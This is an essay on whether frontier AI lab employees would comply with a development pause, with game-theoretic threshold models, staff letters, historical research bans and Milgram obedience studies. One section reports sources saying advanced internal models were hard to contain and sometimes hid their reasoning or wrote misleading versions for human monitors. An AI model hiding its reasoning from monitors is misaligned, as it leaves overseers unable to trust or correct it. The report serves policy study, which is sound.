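An employee could sign the letter and, without contradicting herself, refuse a request that only her company pause. She could quote to the oversight body the signers' main argument, that competition stops any one company from slowing down. Saul Reynolds-Haertle of Anthropic wrote in a comment on his signature that "we can't do this unless everyone does".

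In the earlier calculation, an employee complies if b, her estimate of the chance that rivals are pausing, is above L / (S + L), where S is the value she puts on a shared pause and L is the loss from pausing alone. The letter is some evidence that S is high for many staff. If S is 6 instead of 3 and L stays at 2, the threshold falls from 0.4 to 0.25. But the letter did nothing to reduce L, and an employee who thought there was only a 10% chance that rivals would pause would still refuse.

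The letter may have raised b a little. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, signed it because it would help establish "common knowledge" that the companies may need to coordinate. Something is common knowledge if everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on. Jeff Klingner, an engineer at Google, thought coordination would become possible once people at laboratories in both China and the United States could see that the others also wanted to slow down. Still, the signers said what they want to happen, and most of them do not decide whether their company pauses.

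Axios called the companies' position a "classic prisoner's dilemma" because a laboratory that slows down alone risks defeat. That risk also exists in an assurance game, where each side prefers to slow down if the others do, and Klingner and Reynolds-Haertle seem to think they are in one. If they are right, verification could help a great deal, though their executives and investors may prefer to pull ahead while rivals slow down.

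### Reasons for opposing a pause

Employees who declined to sign do not seem to have said publicly why. The best evidence of staff objections comes from people who signed with reservations, whose objections are presumably milder than those of outright opponents. Only 70 of the first 1,134 signers left a comment.

Several staff were worried about China. Dylan Moore, who works on robotics at OpenAI, wrote that the United States should keep its lead and avoid slowing down while competitors advance. His colleague Alex Zhao thought American laboratories could coordinate fairly easily, but he saw an arms race with China as a much larger threat. Proof that Anthropic had paused would do little to persuade someone with this worry to accept a pause at OpenAI, because no American oversight body can inspect Chinese laboratories. Fortune (2026) reported that some experts favour a deal like those on nuclear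 arms, with verification and limits on both sides. Michael Thiessen, an engineer at Google, was more hopeful and noted that China had shown interest in cooperating on safety.

Other staff do not want to delay the benefits of AI. Vie McCoy of OpenAI signed the letter but is "not in favor of stopping", and promised a fight against any permanent pause to followers who hope AI will end death and disease. An employee with this view might accept a two-month pause with a clear end, but resist one that lasted until a committee was satisfied.

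Some signers distrusted whoever would control the pace. Luke Drago of Thinking Machines wrote that many proposals for a pause would put control of AI in a few hands. Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI called his endorsement conflicted because he opposed regulatory capture (rules that end up serving the companies they are meant to restrain) and was wary of how any government might use such powerful technology. Brandon Houghton, also of OpenAI, warned that rules covering only public models could lead to the most advanced systems being kept where outsiders can't see them. His objection applies to a halt to public release, which is the easiest kind of pause to verify.

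The timing of a request could also matter. Danny Sawyer, a researcher at Google, signed the letter because he preferred a carefully planned method of pacing to a sudden reaction to a crisis, which he feared could do more harm than good. An oversight body is most likely to ask for a pause during a crisis. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic, who also signed, wanted the option of slowing down but did not think the present pace was dangerous yet. Both could reasonably refuse a request to pause that came the day after they signed.

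### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had signed the letter, resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data. In posts quoted by Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race*, he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". He urged other researchers to demand different conditions.

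Coxon left Anthropic after four months, giving up shares that would have vested after six, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. His sincerity is therefore hard to doubt, though he could still be wrong about the companies. He also said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat a competitor, but he worried about what it would do as the pressure grew.

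His posts, which Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* translated into Turkish, explain why people keep building something they fear. He thought many OpenAI staff had not fully taken in the risks, while Anthropic staff understood them well but believed that nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to get there first. If he is right, the two staffs might resist a pause for different reasons. Anthropic's would have a high S and a low b, so evidence that rivals had stopped could change their minds. OpenAI's would have a low S and would first need convincing that there was a danger. However, this is one man's impression of thousands of people, and he knew Anthropic only briefly.

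Some of Coxon's colleagues agreed with him. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. In a private group chat, another employee wrote that Coxon had said "what we've all been saying". The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026) drew on interviews with a dozen employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google. Six of them said that some staff were urging top executives to pause development until there were proper safeguards. Staff had also begun to organise, for example in the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff.

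Those requests went further than the letter, with staff pressing for a slower pace instead of resisting an oversight body. Executives gave them a partial answer. Two people who attended a staff meeting at OpenAI that week said Altman had told employees the company was willing to slow down alongside its rivals, but he did not offer to do so alone. Two other sources told The Irish Times that the companies feared antitrust trouble if they agreed on a pause among themselves.

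A resignation may also make a later pause harder to keep. Coxon would probably have complied with a pause willingly, and might have noticed if his team had not. If the people who most want a slower pace leave, the oversight body loses its most likely allies inside the company. His departure could still have helped by encouraging those who stayed to speak up, as one member of the group chat thought.

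### Doubts about unreleased models

Mills (2026), in *AI employees sound alarm*, reported for Axios that by November many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. She cited more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates, who said that the models were difficult or impossible to contain in some tests, and that the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version for human monitors.

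The sources disagreed about what to do. Some thought researchers could fix the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely. They also debated keeping future models for internal use only. An oversight body might therefore find many supporters for a halt to public release, but lose some of them if it asked researchers to give up the same models in their own work. An Anthropic spokesperson objected to relying on internal use, telling Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Anthropic said it had delayed pretraining of a recent model to improve security. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases.

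Two dozen sources are very few for an estimate of staff opinion, though a lot for a news report. Some may have worked elsewhere, and even if all were current employees, they would make up about 0.2% of the two companies' combined headcount on LinkedIn. Worried people also have more reason to talk to a reporter than contented ones. The report is good evidence that serious doubts exist inside both companies and that some staff fear executives will choose profit over safety, but it cannot show whether "many" means a tenth of the staff or most of them.

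### Surveys of researchers

A survey with a known sample would be better evidence, but nobody appears to have published one of AI company staff about pausing. The closest surveys covered a wider group and a different subject. In AI Impacts' 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, the typical respondent gave a 5% chance that advances in AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe, according to Fortune (2026). The figure was 10% when the question was specifically about humans losing control of advanced AI.

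In the 2023 edition, some 73% of researchers also reported substantial or extreme concern about AI-enabled biological weapons, and 86% about disinformation. But many of the respondents did not work at the companies that would have to pause, and these answers were about what might happen to the world, not what the respondents would do. A researcher who sees a 10% chance of catastrophe may want to stop, or may think that careful people like her should keep working on the problem.

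A useful survey would have to specify the request. Researchers could ask staff whether they would stop work on a named kind of model for three months if their board asked, first if rivals had not paused, then if rivals claimed to have paused, and then if an outside inspector had confirmed it. The differences between the answers would show how much verification matters to staff. Answers about a hypothetical pause might still predict behaviour poorly, since it is easy to promise cooperation in a survey.

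### A promise to stop if others do

*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a May 2026 post on LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI risk, proposed a survey of this kind and a conditional pledge to act on the results. Each researcher would agree to stop work on advancing AI models for at least K months, but only if at least N employees of every frontier laboratory signed the same statement. The post left both numbers open.

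Researchers could keep the pledge by taking a holiday or unpaid leave, by walking out against company policy, or by coming to work and refusing to do anything except safety research. A website would check that each signer worked at one of the laboratories but keep the names secret until enough people had signed. In the meantime it would publish a running total for each company, under labels such as "Org. A". The author hoped that these totals would impress governments even if the pledge never took effect, because the signers would be promising to make a sacrifice.

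The pledge addresses the fear of pausing alone, since nobody has to stop until others have promised to stop too. But it does not guarantee that they will keep their promises. A researcher who wanted her own company to get ahead could sign, wait for her rivals to stop, and keep working. Publishing the signers' names would expose her to some shame, but her co-signers would still need a way to find out what she was working on.

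The requirement to reach N at every laboratory is hard to meet. The proposed list was OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. If everyone who signed the July letter on its first day had also made the pledge, and N had been 50, the four American companies with the most signers would have met it. But thezvi noted that xAI, by then part of SpaceX, was conspicuously missing from the letter, so the pledge would not have taken effect even with another thousand signatures at Anthropic. The organisers could drop the laboratories that are hardest to recruit from, but then researchers who worry about China or xAI would have less reason to sign.

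The post also listed personal risks. Researchers who walked out could lose their jobs, and some could not afford months without pay. An employee on an H-1B visa would have 60 days to find a new sponsor after being dismissed. Staff of Chinese laboratories might face worse than unemployment. These risks apply to staff who stop work against their employer's wishes. If the employer accepted an oversight body's request to pause, the risks would mostly fall on staff who refused to stop. Employees who depend on a visa might therefore be among the most likely to comply with an official pause, though among the least likely to join an unofficial one.

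The author also knew of no risk-free way to confirm that someone worked at a laboratory without alerting the employer, and thought the survey would probably need approval from a research ethics board. A commenter questioned whether a walkout would slow progress much if progress depends more on computing power than on researchers. The author replied that the laboratories still needed their researchers, but conceded that the time when a walkout could have a major effect might be ending.

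The author could not lead the project and offered it to anyone who wanted it. The survey was only a plan when the post appeared, and it is unclear whether anyone has run it since.

### Why similar staffs can behave differently

Even a good survey might not predict what a company's staff would do, because people watch one another before they act. In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter modeled this by assigning each person a threshold, the number of others who must have joined before that person will.

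Suppose each of 100 employees will stop work once a certain number of colleagues have stopped, and these thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The employee with threshold 0 stops without waiting for anyone, and the one with threshold 1 then joins. Two people have now stopped, which is enough for the employee with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 have stopped.

If the employee with threshold 1 had threshold 2 instead, the first employee would still stop, but nobody else would be willing to follow just one person, and the other 99 would keep working. The average threshold would rise only from 49.50 to 49.51, which no survey could detect. An observer who saw only the two results would probably think that the first group of staff believed in the pause and the second opposed it.

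OpenAI and Anthropic could therefore respond to the same request in opposite ways even if their employees held almost identical views. The model is also a reason to be careful when comparing the 2023 and 2026 letters. A letter signed by 97% of staff may have reached that share in large part because a few people signed early, and one signed by 4% may have come close to setting off a cascade of signatures.

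In this model, if the employee with threshold 0 resigns before the request arrives, nobody goes first and the other 99 all keep working. The resignation of someone like Coxon could have this effect, though his colleagues might instead count it as the first step and follow it.

A conditional pledge can restart a process that has stalled. If the pledge in the second group needs three signatures, the employee with threshold 0 is willing to sign, and so are the two with threshold 2, because each knows two others will stop at the same time. Once those three have stopped, the employee with threshold 3 joins, then the one with threshold 4, and eventually all 100. A pledge that needs N signatures can take effect if at least N people have thresholds of N − 1 or lower. A pledge that needed only two signatures would fail here, because only one person has a threshold of 1 or lower.

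The model treats all colleagues as equally influential, but a chief scientist who stopped work might persuade more people than 20 junior engineers. It also assumes that everyone can see who has joined, which is plausible for a public letter but less so for people who quietly stop using an AI model. The same process can also work against a pause, because if the 100 employees were deciding whether to go back to work early, one impatient person could lead them all to return.

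Before requesting a pause, an oversight body could invite staff to state in confidence how many colleagues would have to pause before they would do the same, and publish only the totals. It would then know whether it needed to persuade most of the company or only the two or three people who could lead the others to pause.

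## Two earlier bans without inspectors: recombinant DNA and Soviet biological weapons

Unlike the signers of the 2026 letter, eleven scientists in the United States promised in July 1974 to put off certain gene-splicing experiments, and they asked colleagues around the world to join them. No inspector checked whether anyone complied, but apparently everyone did. The Soviet Union's promise to give up biological weapons took effect in March 1975, also without inspectors. The Soviet government broke it for well over a decade, in a program that employed tens of thousands of people.

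### The gene-splicing moratorium

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different organisms. In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student of Paul Berg's at Stanford, told a summer course that she planned to put genes from a monkey tumour virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, who taught the course, urged Berg to stop the experiment. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, Berg held off because he could not be certain that he and his staff were safe.

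By 1973 other researchers had shown that spliced DNA could reproduce inside bacteria, and the National Academy of Sciences asked Berg for advice. His committee replied with a public letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, in which Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974) asked scientists to defer two types of experiment: giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and joining DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself in bacteria. They urged caution, but not a pause, in splicing other animal DNA. They admitted that the risk was potential rather than demonstrated, and that some worthwhile experiments might never happen. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US government funder of biomedical research, to set up an advisory committee.

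In February 1975 about 150 people, including 16 journalists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide what should follow. They concluded, over some loud objections, that the research should go ahead under strict rules. NIH's new committee immediately adopted their draft as interim rules, so the voluntary phase lasted about seven months. In June 1976 NIH issued full guidelines, which set precautions for each class of experiment, from ordinary laboratory practice to airlocks and protective clothing, and required specially weakened bacteria for some of the work.

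### Why scientists complied

Berg, who organised the recombinant DNA moratorium, wrote in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (2004) that it was "universally observed", though he had no inspection reports to go on. Robert Cook-Deegan, a physician who reviewed research bans for a US bioethics commission in 1997, wrote more cautiously that no violations of the voluntary phase are known (*Do Research Moratoria Work?*). A scientist who did a forbidden experiment and never mentioned it would not appear in that record. But she would have gained little, because academic credit comes from publishing, and a paper would have revealed the violation to her rivals.

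Cook-Deegan thinks scientists complied at first because they were genuinely worried, and later because they understood that a breach could lose them the public's trust and endanger the whole field. Berg also recalled that they did not want others to set the rules. *Trust in Science*, an article about a proposed ban on editing inherited human genes, quotes him saying earlier that researchers "feared that a public debate would place crippling restrictions" on molecular biology. This fear was reasonable, since the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, temporarily banned the research, and over several years members of Congress introduced sixteen bills to regulate it, though none became law.

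The way the scientists made the request probably helped too. Two members of Berg's committee described its recommendations at scientific meetings in May and June 1974, before the letter appeared, and the audience at the Ghent meeting generally agreed (*Asilomar Across the Atlantic*). OpenAI's staff had no such preparation when their board dismissed Altman in 2023. The signatories were also giving something up, since two of them, Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, had just developed the most promising way of copying genes in bacteria.

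The sacrifice was limited, however, because only two types of experiment stopped and scientists could expect a decision within months. Cook-Deegan compares the scientists to racing drivers holding their positions for a few laps under a caution flag, which is easier to accept than a permanent limit on the engine.

In November 1974, four months after the letter and during the moratorium, Stanford applied for a patent on Boyer and Cohen's technique (Yi, 2025, *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*). This did not break the moratorium, which covered experiments. But some Stanford biochemists had reservations, and the university's patent manager discussed with them how other scientists would see its motives in seeking a patent while advising the field to "go slow". Two researchers who had worked on the experiments refused to sign away their claims as inventors. Most people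 in the field did not learn of the application until after Asilomar. If they had known earlier, some might have felt that two of the people who had asked them to stop were securing the profits while they waited.

### What NIH's rules added

After 1976 NIH could withhold money from anyone who broke its guidelines, and it funded the vast majority of recombinant DNA projects. Each university that took NIH money had to have a biosafety committee, and the scientist in charge of a project had to report safety problems to NIH in writing. Companies that did not need NIH's money followed the guidelines voluntarily.

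Charles Thomas of Harvard Medical School had helped to write the guidelines but called the dangers "imaginary". When an environmental group discovered that NIH had no formal agreement on file for his experiments, NIH froze his funding for recombinant DNA work for five months. Investigators interviewed the people in his laboratory, and none said he had ever broken the rules. However, the investigators found that he had misled Harvard's biosafety committee to hurry its approval. Thomas complied with a rule he thought pointless, but his funder could stop his work.

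### The insulin gene at San Francisco

In early 1977 several groups were racing to clone the insulin gene, including one led by William Rutter and Howard Goodman at the University of California, San Francisco, and another at Harvard. To clone a gene, researchers insert it into a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy. Rutter said his group had delayed its experiments while it waited for NIH to allow a better plasmid. The group preferred pBR322, which came from Boyer's laboratory at the same university.

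In mid-January NIH's advisory committee provisionally approved the plasmid pBR322, but nobody could use it until NIH's director had certified it. Boyer phoned his laboratory with the news, and a colleague phoned Axel Ullrich, a German researcher who had been in the country for six months. Ullrich apparently did not know that approval differed from certification. He told Rutter, who agreed to the experiment without checking. A second researcher, Peter Seeburg, used the same plasmid to clone the gene for growth hormone.

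So far this was a misunderstanding, much like the confusion at OpenAI in September 2026 over who should stop a training run. But on 4 February, Ullrich and several colleagues learned at a meeting that the director had not certified pBR322. They made no new clones, but they kept growing and examining the ones they had until at least 3 March. The university's biosafety committee later found "no satisfactory explanation" for the continued work.

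An NIH official told Goodman on 1 March that the plasmid was not certified, and Goodman told Rutter. Neither filed a report. Instead, Rutter phoned NIH's deputy director, DeWitt Stetten. Rutter later testified that he meant the call "to convey the fact, but not to create a need to disclose". After the call, Ullrich destroyed the bacteria. He cloned the gene again with another plasmid, which NIH certified in April. Rutter and Goodman announced their success at a press conference in May but did not mention the first attempt.

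That month, the chair of the university's biosafety committee heard rumours that came from a technician in Rutter's laboratory. He raised the matter at a meeting in June, but the committee got an incomplete account and did not realise that anyone had broken the rules. The public learned of it on 30 September from an article by Nicholas Wade in *Science*. In October, The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Violations* (1977) reported that scientists in the field were asking how the San Francisco group had finished so quickly under such strict rules when a Harvard group was taking much longer.

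The Senate held hearings in November, and the university and NIH investigated but took no further action. By then new data had shown that pBR322 was safe, and the director had certified it in July.

In December 1995, a federal judge in a patent lawsuit between the university and the drug company Eli Lilly found that the San Francisco researchers had gone on using DNA from the forbidden experiment and had published the results as if they came from the permitted plasmid. Goodman and Rutter testified that they had destroyed the material, but the judge did not believe them. The judge also cited Goodman's notes of a March 1977 call to Genentech, a biotechnology company Boyer had co-founded: "Lay low. Not approved. Can't apply for patent yet." The university appealed, and the findings were still in dispute when Cook-Deegan wrote about them.

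At least half a dozen people knew of the breach before Wade did, including DeWitt Stetten, deputy director of NIH, the agency that enforced the rules. Personnel-based verification could fail in the same way if an overseer learns of a breach informally and tells no one else. NIH also had a reason to avoid a scandal. Its director was trying to persuade Congress to leave the rules flexible, and Cook-Deegan thinks that news of the breach that spring might have ruined his chances. That does not prove that Stetten kept quiet for this reason.

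### Biopreparat

The chairman of the opening session at Asilomar excluded military uses of gene splicing from the discussion. In *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*, Cobb (2025) regrets that Matthew Meselson, a molecular biologist who campaigned against biological weapons, was absent. The Biological Weapons Convention came into force a month after the meeting. It bans the development, production and transfer of biological weapons, but its members had not agreed on any system of inspection.

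The Soviet Union joined the convention but secretly expanded its weapons programme. The programme included five military facilities and nearly 50 institutes and factories disguised as civilian, according to *Bioweapons from Russia* in Issues in Science and Technology. Many of these belonged to Biopreparat, supposedly a pharmaceutical enterprise. Its former first deputy director, Alibek (1999), told Congress that he had been responsible for about 32,000 employees at 40 facilities, and that Biopreparat had more than half of the programme's staff and sites.

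Secrecy hid much of the Soviet program from its own employees as well as from outsiders. According to a National Defense University study, the Communist Party's leaders and the military's General Staff made the high-level decisions, and even Biopreparat's managers lacked the clearance to learn about them. A technician who grew bacteria might not have known whether they were for a vaccine or a weapon. One who suspected a weapon could still have assumed that someone with higher clearance had settled whether it was legal.

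There is much less evidence about why the better-informed employees stayed. Career rewards probably mattered. Alibek ran one of the Soviet Union's largest production plants before he became Biopreparat's deputy director, according to a University of Maryland presentation (2013). A scientist who refused such work could not have moved to a competing employer, because the state controlled the whole field, and she might have feared punishment beyond dismissal.

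Soviet scientists who believed the Americans were cheating would have found their own work easier to justify. The United States had renounced its biological weapons in 1969, but without inspections a Soviet scientist had no independent proof of this. The US government also spread covert disinformation about biological warfare, which could have added to the suspicion. An employee who was willing to stop only if the Americans had stopped, and who was sure they had not, would have seen no reason to comply. It is unclear how many employees believed this at the time, or how many adopted the belief later as an excuse.

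### The two defectors

In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of Biopreparat's four main research institutes, asked for asylum at the British embassy in Paris. He described a network of secret laboratories, disguised as a commercial organisation, that employed several thousand scientists and technicians, according to his obituary in The Guardian, *Vladimir Pasechnik* (Wright, 2001). British intelligence questioned him for several years, and a newspaper first published his story in 1994. Alibek defected in 1992, confirmed that the programme had been enormous, and later described it in a memoir, *Biohazard* (Alibek and Handelman, 1999).

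Alibek's testimony warrants some caution. The Los Angeles Times' *Selling the threat of bioterrorism* reported doubts about his reliability and that, by his own count, he had won about $28 million in federal grants or contracts for himself or organisations connected with him. Officials still valued his account of the Soviet programme. Pasechnik had independently described the same organisation, and Russian president Boris Yeltsin admitted in the 1990s that the weapons programme had existed.

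The breach did not come out quickly, even though Biopreparat had a large staff. Suppose only one in a hundred of its 32,000 employees, or 320 people, understood that the work broke the convention. If each had a 2% chance of telling an outsider, as in the earlier example of a broken pause, and they decided independently, the chance that all would stay silent is 0.98^320, or about 0.2%. Yet the first major defector, Pasechnik, left more than 14 years after the convention took effect. Western intelligence may have had other informants whose names it never released. Even so, the people who knew were probably much less willing to talk than the example assumes, or had no safe way to do so.

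### Four differences between the two bans

Leading researchers who had stopped their own experiments asked Berg's colleagues to do the same. Biopreparat's staff received no such request. Their government had promised to follow the ban and then employed them to break it, so they violated it by doing their jobs. Staff at an AI company would be in the same position if executives announced a pause but privately told a team to carry on, and loyalty to the company would then work against the pause.

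Molecular biology was also far more open to scrutiny by peers than Soviet weapons research. Researchers met at conferences, moved between laboratories and read one another's papers closely enough to notice when a result had come too fast. In 1980 Martin Cline, a physician at the University of California, Los Angeles, secretly tried gene therapy on two patients abroad, and rumours spread among blood specialists within months. He lost several grants and resigned as head of his department. Biopreparat's scientists could not discuss their work openly, and foreign colleagues who might have recognised a weapons project saw what looked like a civilian institute.

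Scientists' beliefs about their rivals also differed. A biologist in 1974 could see that her strongest competitors had signed Berg's letter. A Soviet scientist who suspected the Americans had no such letter to read and no shared conference where he could ask. By 1977 the San Francisco group knew that others were chasing the same gene, and a wait of a few weeks could decide who won. The group had no particular reason to think that Harvard was cheating, which suggests that fear of losing a race can be enough to tempt people to bend a rule.

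Cline's experiments stayed secret for about three months, and the San Francisco breach stayed secret for nearly eight months after the February meeting. Biopreparat's breach lasted more than 14 years before Pasechnik told the British about it. The Soviet government did not admit that it had a biological weapons program even after a 1979 accident at a military facility in Sverdlovsk killed at least 64 people.

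### How far an AI company resembles either

Like the biologists of 1974, many AI researchers know one another, and some of the most senior have publicly warned about their own work. But a biologist who broke the moratorium had to publish to benefit, whereas an AI company can profit from a forbidden model by using it internally. The biologists also shared a funder that could punish them, while AI companies depend on investors who mostly want faster progress. Far less money was at stake in 1974. Genentech did not yet exist, whereas investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in 2026. Berg doubted in 2004 that a meeting like Asilomar could settle later disputes in biology, partly because economic self-interest had become so common.

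The San Francisco laboratory of 1977 is probably a closer match for an AI company than the scientists at Asilomar. Its researchers were in a race, misunderstood a technical permission given by phone, and had a valuable result by the time their superiors found out. Goodman was already discussing money with two companies that March. If an AI team learned halfway through a promising training run that a pause covered it, its engineers would be similarly tempted to finish the run and explain afterwards.

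AI companies also share some features with Biopreparat. They restrict what each team knows to protect trade secrets, and they run permitted and forbidden work on the same chips, much as Soviet institutes could hide weapons research behind civilian biology. Some of their staff believe China will not slow down, and they have no inspections to check that belief against.

The main difference between the Soviet program and AI companies is state coercion. Pasechnik had to leave his country to speak. Jacob Coxon could resign from Anthropic and post his reasons online, and other insiders could talk to reporters about unreleased models. An AI company can dismiss or sue employees, which frightens many people, but it cannot imprison them. Employees could face prison for speaking if a government took over a laboratory's work and classified it.

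A secret breach at an AI company would therefore probably come out in months, as the one at San Francisco did, rather than decades. But even if the news came out as quickly as the rumours about Cline did, it would come long after the end of a pause as short as OpenAI's in September 2026.

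## What experiments on obedience, trust and cooperation predict

American biologists and Soviet weapons scientists differed in so many ways that it is hard to tell which difference determined whether they kept to a ban. Laboratory experiments can vary one condition at a time, but the classic ones didn't involve AI staff or a pause, and their participants often wanted different things than AI staff would.

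### When two authorities disagree

In *Behavioral Study of Obedience* (1963), the Yale psychologist Milgram told volunteers they were helping with research on learning. An experimenter told each volunteer to give another man an electric shock for every wrong answer, moving up one switch each time on a machine with 30 switches, from 15 to 450 volts. The other man was an actor and received no shocks. Of the 40 volunteers, 26 continued to the last switch.

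In a later variation, 20 volunteers met two experimenters who were dressed alike and took turns giving instructions. At 150 volts, when the victim first protested strongly, one experimenter told the volunteer to stop and the other told him to go on. One volunteer had already quit, 18 stopped at that point, and the last stopped one step later. Kühl (2009), in *How ordinary organisations produce brutality*, compares this to a company where staff answer to two bosses and notes that many volunteers tried to work out which experimenter was in charge.

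Kühl and Scientific American both report that nobody reached 450 volts in this variation. But in *Meta-Milgram* (2014), Haslam, Loughnan and Perry checked the original data sheets and counted 4 of the 20 participants going to the end in the variation's second part. Even by that count, the disagreement cut full obedience from 65% to 20%.

This result doesn't imply that staff would pause a deployed model if OpenAI's committee told them to stop and the chief executive told them to continue. Each new shock required the volunteer to press a switch, so doing nothing ended the shocks. A deployed model keeps running until somebody turns it off, so staff who waited for their bosses to agree would leave it in service. Disagreement between the committee and the chief executive is more likely to delay a launch that still needs someone's approval.

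Most volunteers also did not want to continue. When the experimenter let volunteers choose the voltage, only 1 of 40 went to 450 volts. The disagreement therefore gave them an excuse to do what they preferred, and engineers who wanted to keep a model running could use a disagreement in the same way.

Two more variations tested unequal authorities. In one, the experimenter took the victim's place, and an actor posing as an ordinary participant insisted on continuing after the experimenter asked to stop. Every volunteer stopped at the experimenter's first protest. In the other, two experimenters tossed a coin to decide which of them would take the victim's place while the other gave the orders. Thirteen of 20 volunteers went to 450 volts, the same share as in the original experiment. Although the man in the victim's chair was still an experimenter, he no longer controlled the session. A chief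 executive who runs the company every day might similarly outweigh a part-time committee with a better legal claim to authority, unless staff clearly understood that the committee ranked above the chief executive.

Psychologists disagree about why the volunteers obeyed. *Shock Treatment*, which restaged the experiments, disputes the idea that people follow authority blindly and stresses their commitment to a shared cause. On that view, AI staff would follow whoever seemed to serve the mission best, whatever that person's rank. In 2023, OpenAI's staff did side with their chief executive against the board that outranked him. The two explanations differ mainly in what they predict if the chief executive opposes a pause.

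### When colleagues refuse

In *Liberating Effects of Group Pressure* (Milgram, 1965), 40 new volunteers each worked alongside two actors posing as fellow participants. One actor refused to continue after 150 volts and the other after 210. Only 4 of the 40 volunteers then went to the maximum of 450 volts, compared with 26 of 40 who had no partners. None of the roughly twenty variations did more to undermine the experimenter's authority. When the two actors obeyed him and urged the volunteer on, 29 of 40 went to the maximum, but the increase from 26 was small enough that it could be due to chance.

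If executives ordered staff to keep running a model that many already distrusted, two engineers who openly refused might therefore lead others to stop. The experiment is weaker evidence that two engineers who ignored a pause would lead everyone else to do the same. The actors' refusals pushed volunteers towards what they already thought right, whereas group pressure to obey had little effect, perhaps because the experimenter had already persuaded everyone a group could have persuaded. A simple threshold model would not capture this because it leaves out other pressures already pushing people the same way.

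People are also poor judges of how much their colleagues influence them. Of the 36 volunteers who defied the experimenter in this variation, 27 said they would have stopped without the actors' example. But in the group tested without the actors, only 14 of 40 stopped. If the two groups were otherwise alike, about 13 of the 27 were wrong. If an oversight body asked staff afterwards why they had kept to a pause, they would probably understate their colleagues' influence.

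One person's refusal can strengthen another's loyalty. One volunteer who continued to the end explained that two people had already quit, and the research would take far longer if he quit too. An engineer might likewise stay at work during a walkout because she felt that her team could not manage if anyone else left.

Seeing a peer refuse may not reliably reduce obedience. FORRT's *Obedience to Authority* describes how the psychologist Jerry Burger repeated part of Milgram's study in 2009, stopping at 150 volts and screening out people who might react badly. Seeing an actor refuse did not significantly reduce obedience. Miller, in a commentary on Burger's study, cautions that its procedure differed too much from Milgram's to explain clearly why the results differed. A single dissenter may not be enough, since Milgram's volunteers saw two people refuse, one after the other.

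The high level of obedience has held up better. *Perpetrator as a Potential Victim* reports a later experiment in which 35 of 40 participants pressed all ten buttons on the machine. But obedience was not the norm in every setting. Haslam and colleagues found that 44% of the 740 people in 21 of Milgram's conditions went to the end. They also warn that many participants seem to have doubted the set-up, and that the experimenter often departed from his script. Participants who suspected that nobody was being hurt were not making the choice the experiment was meant to measure. Similarly, if an employee complied with a pause because she thought it was a brief publicity exercise, her compliance would not show what she would do if she took the pause seriously.

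### Orders given from a distance

An oversight body would usually reach staff through executives or a written message. When Milgram's experimenter left the room and gave orders by telephone, only 9 of 40 volunteers went to 450 volts. According to Kühl, some volunteers told him they were raising the voltage as ordered when they were giving weaker shocks or none, which protected the victim and avoided an argument. A distant committee should likewise expect few open refusals and some false reports of compliance.

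The wording of a request matters too. Haslam and colleagues found that whether the experimenter gave explicit directions had the strongest effect on obedience. Each team can interpret a request to "show restraint with advanced models" to fit what it already wants to do. A committee would do better to name the model, the systems it runs on and the hour they should stop.

Volunteers were most obedient when they contributed only indirectly. When an actor pressed the switches and the volunteer did only supporting tasks, 37 of 40 continued to the end. Staff who allocate computing power or prepare data are in a similar position. They might be as ready to help a manager secretly break a pause as to help carry it out.

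Volunteers also obeyed more often when they were farther from the victim. About 26 of 40 went to the end when the victim was in another room, compared with 16 when he was in the same room and 12 when they had to hold his hand on a metal plate. When the victim was the volunteer's own friend or relative, only 3 of 20 continued. This is a problem for a pause because it mostly protects strangers who may never be harmed, while the colleagues who lose a launch are sitting nearby. A request would probably persuade more staff if it described what a model had done to a particular hospital or company rather than risks to society.

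### Cooperation without assurance

Obedience experiments do not show what people do when their choice depends on what others are doing. Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, tested this with 44 students in Zurich, in groups of four. Each student had 20 tokens to keep or put into a shared project, and every token in the project paid 0.4 tokens to each member of the group. A student who contributed g tokens therefore earned

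20 − g + 0.4 × (the group's total contribution).

If all four students contributed everything, each earned 32. A student who kept her tokens while the others contributed all of theirs earned 44, and one who contributed everything alone earned 8. If nobody contributed, each had 20. Compared with that, a student gained 12 when everyone contributed (S in the earlier calculation), lost 12 when she contributed alone (L), and gained 24 when only she kept her tokens (T). Because T is larger than S, the game is a prisoner's dilemma.

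The students stated how much they would contribute for each possible average contribution by the other three. Their answers could affect what they were paid, and they played only once, so nobody could gain by building a reputation. Half of them, 22, contributed more when the others did. Thirteen contributed nothing, regardless of what the others gave. Six roughly matched the others' average up to 10 tokens, then gave less as it rose further. The remaining three fitted none of these patterns.

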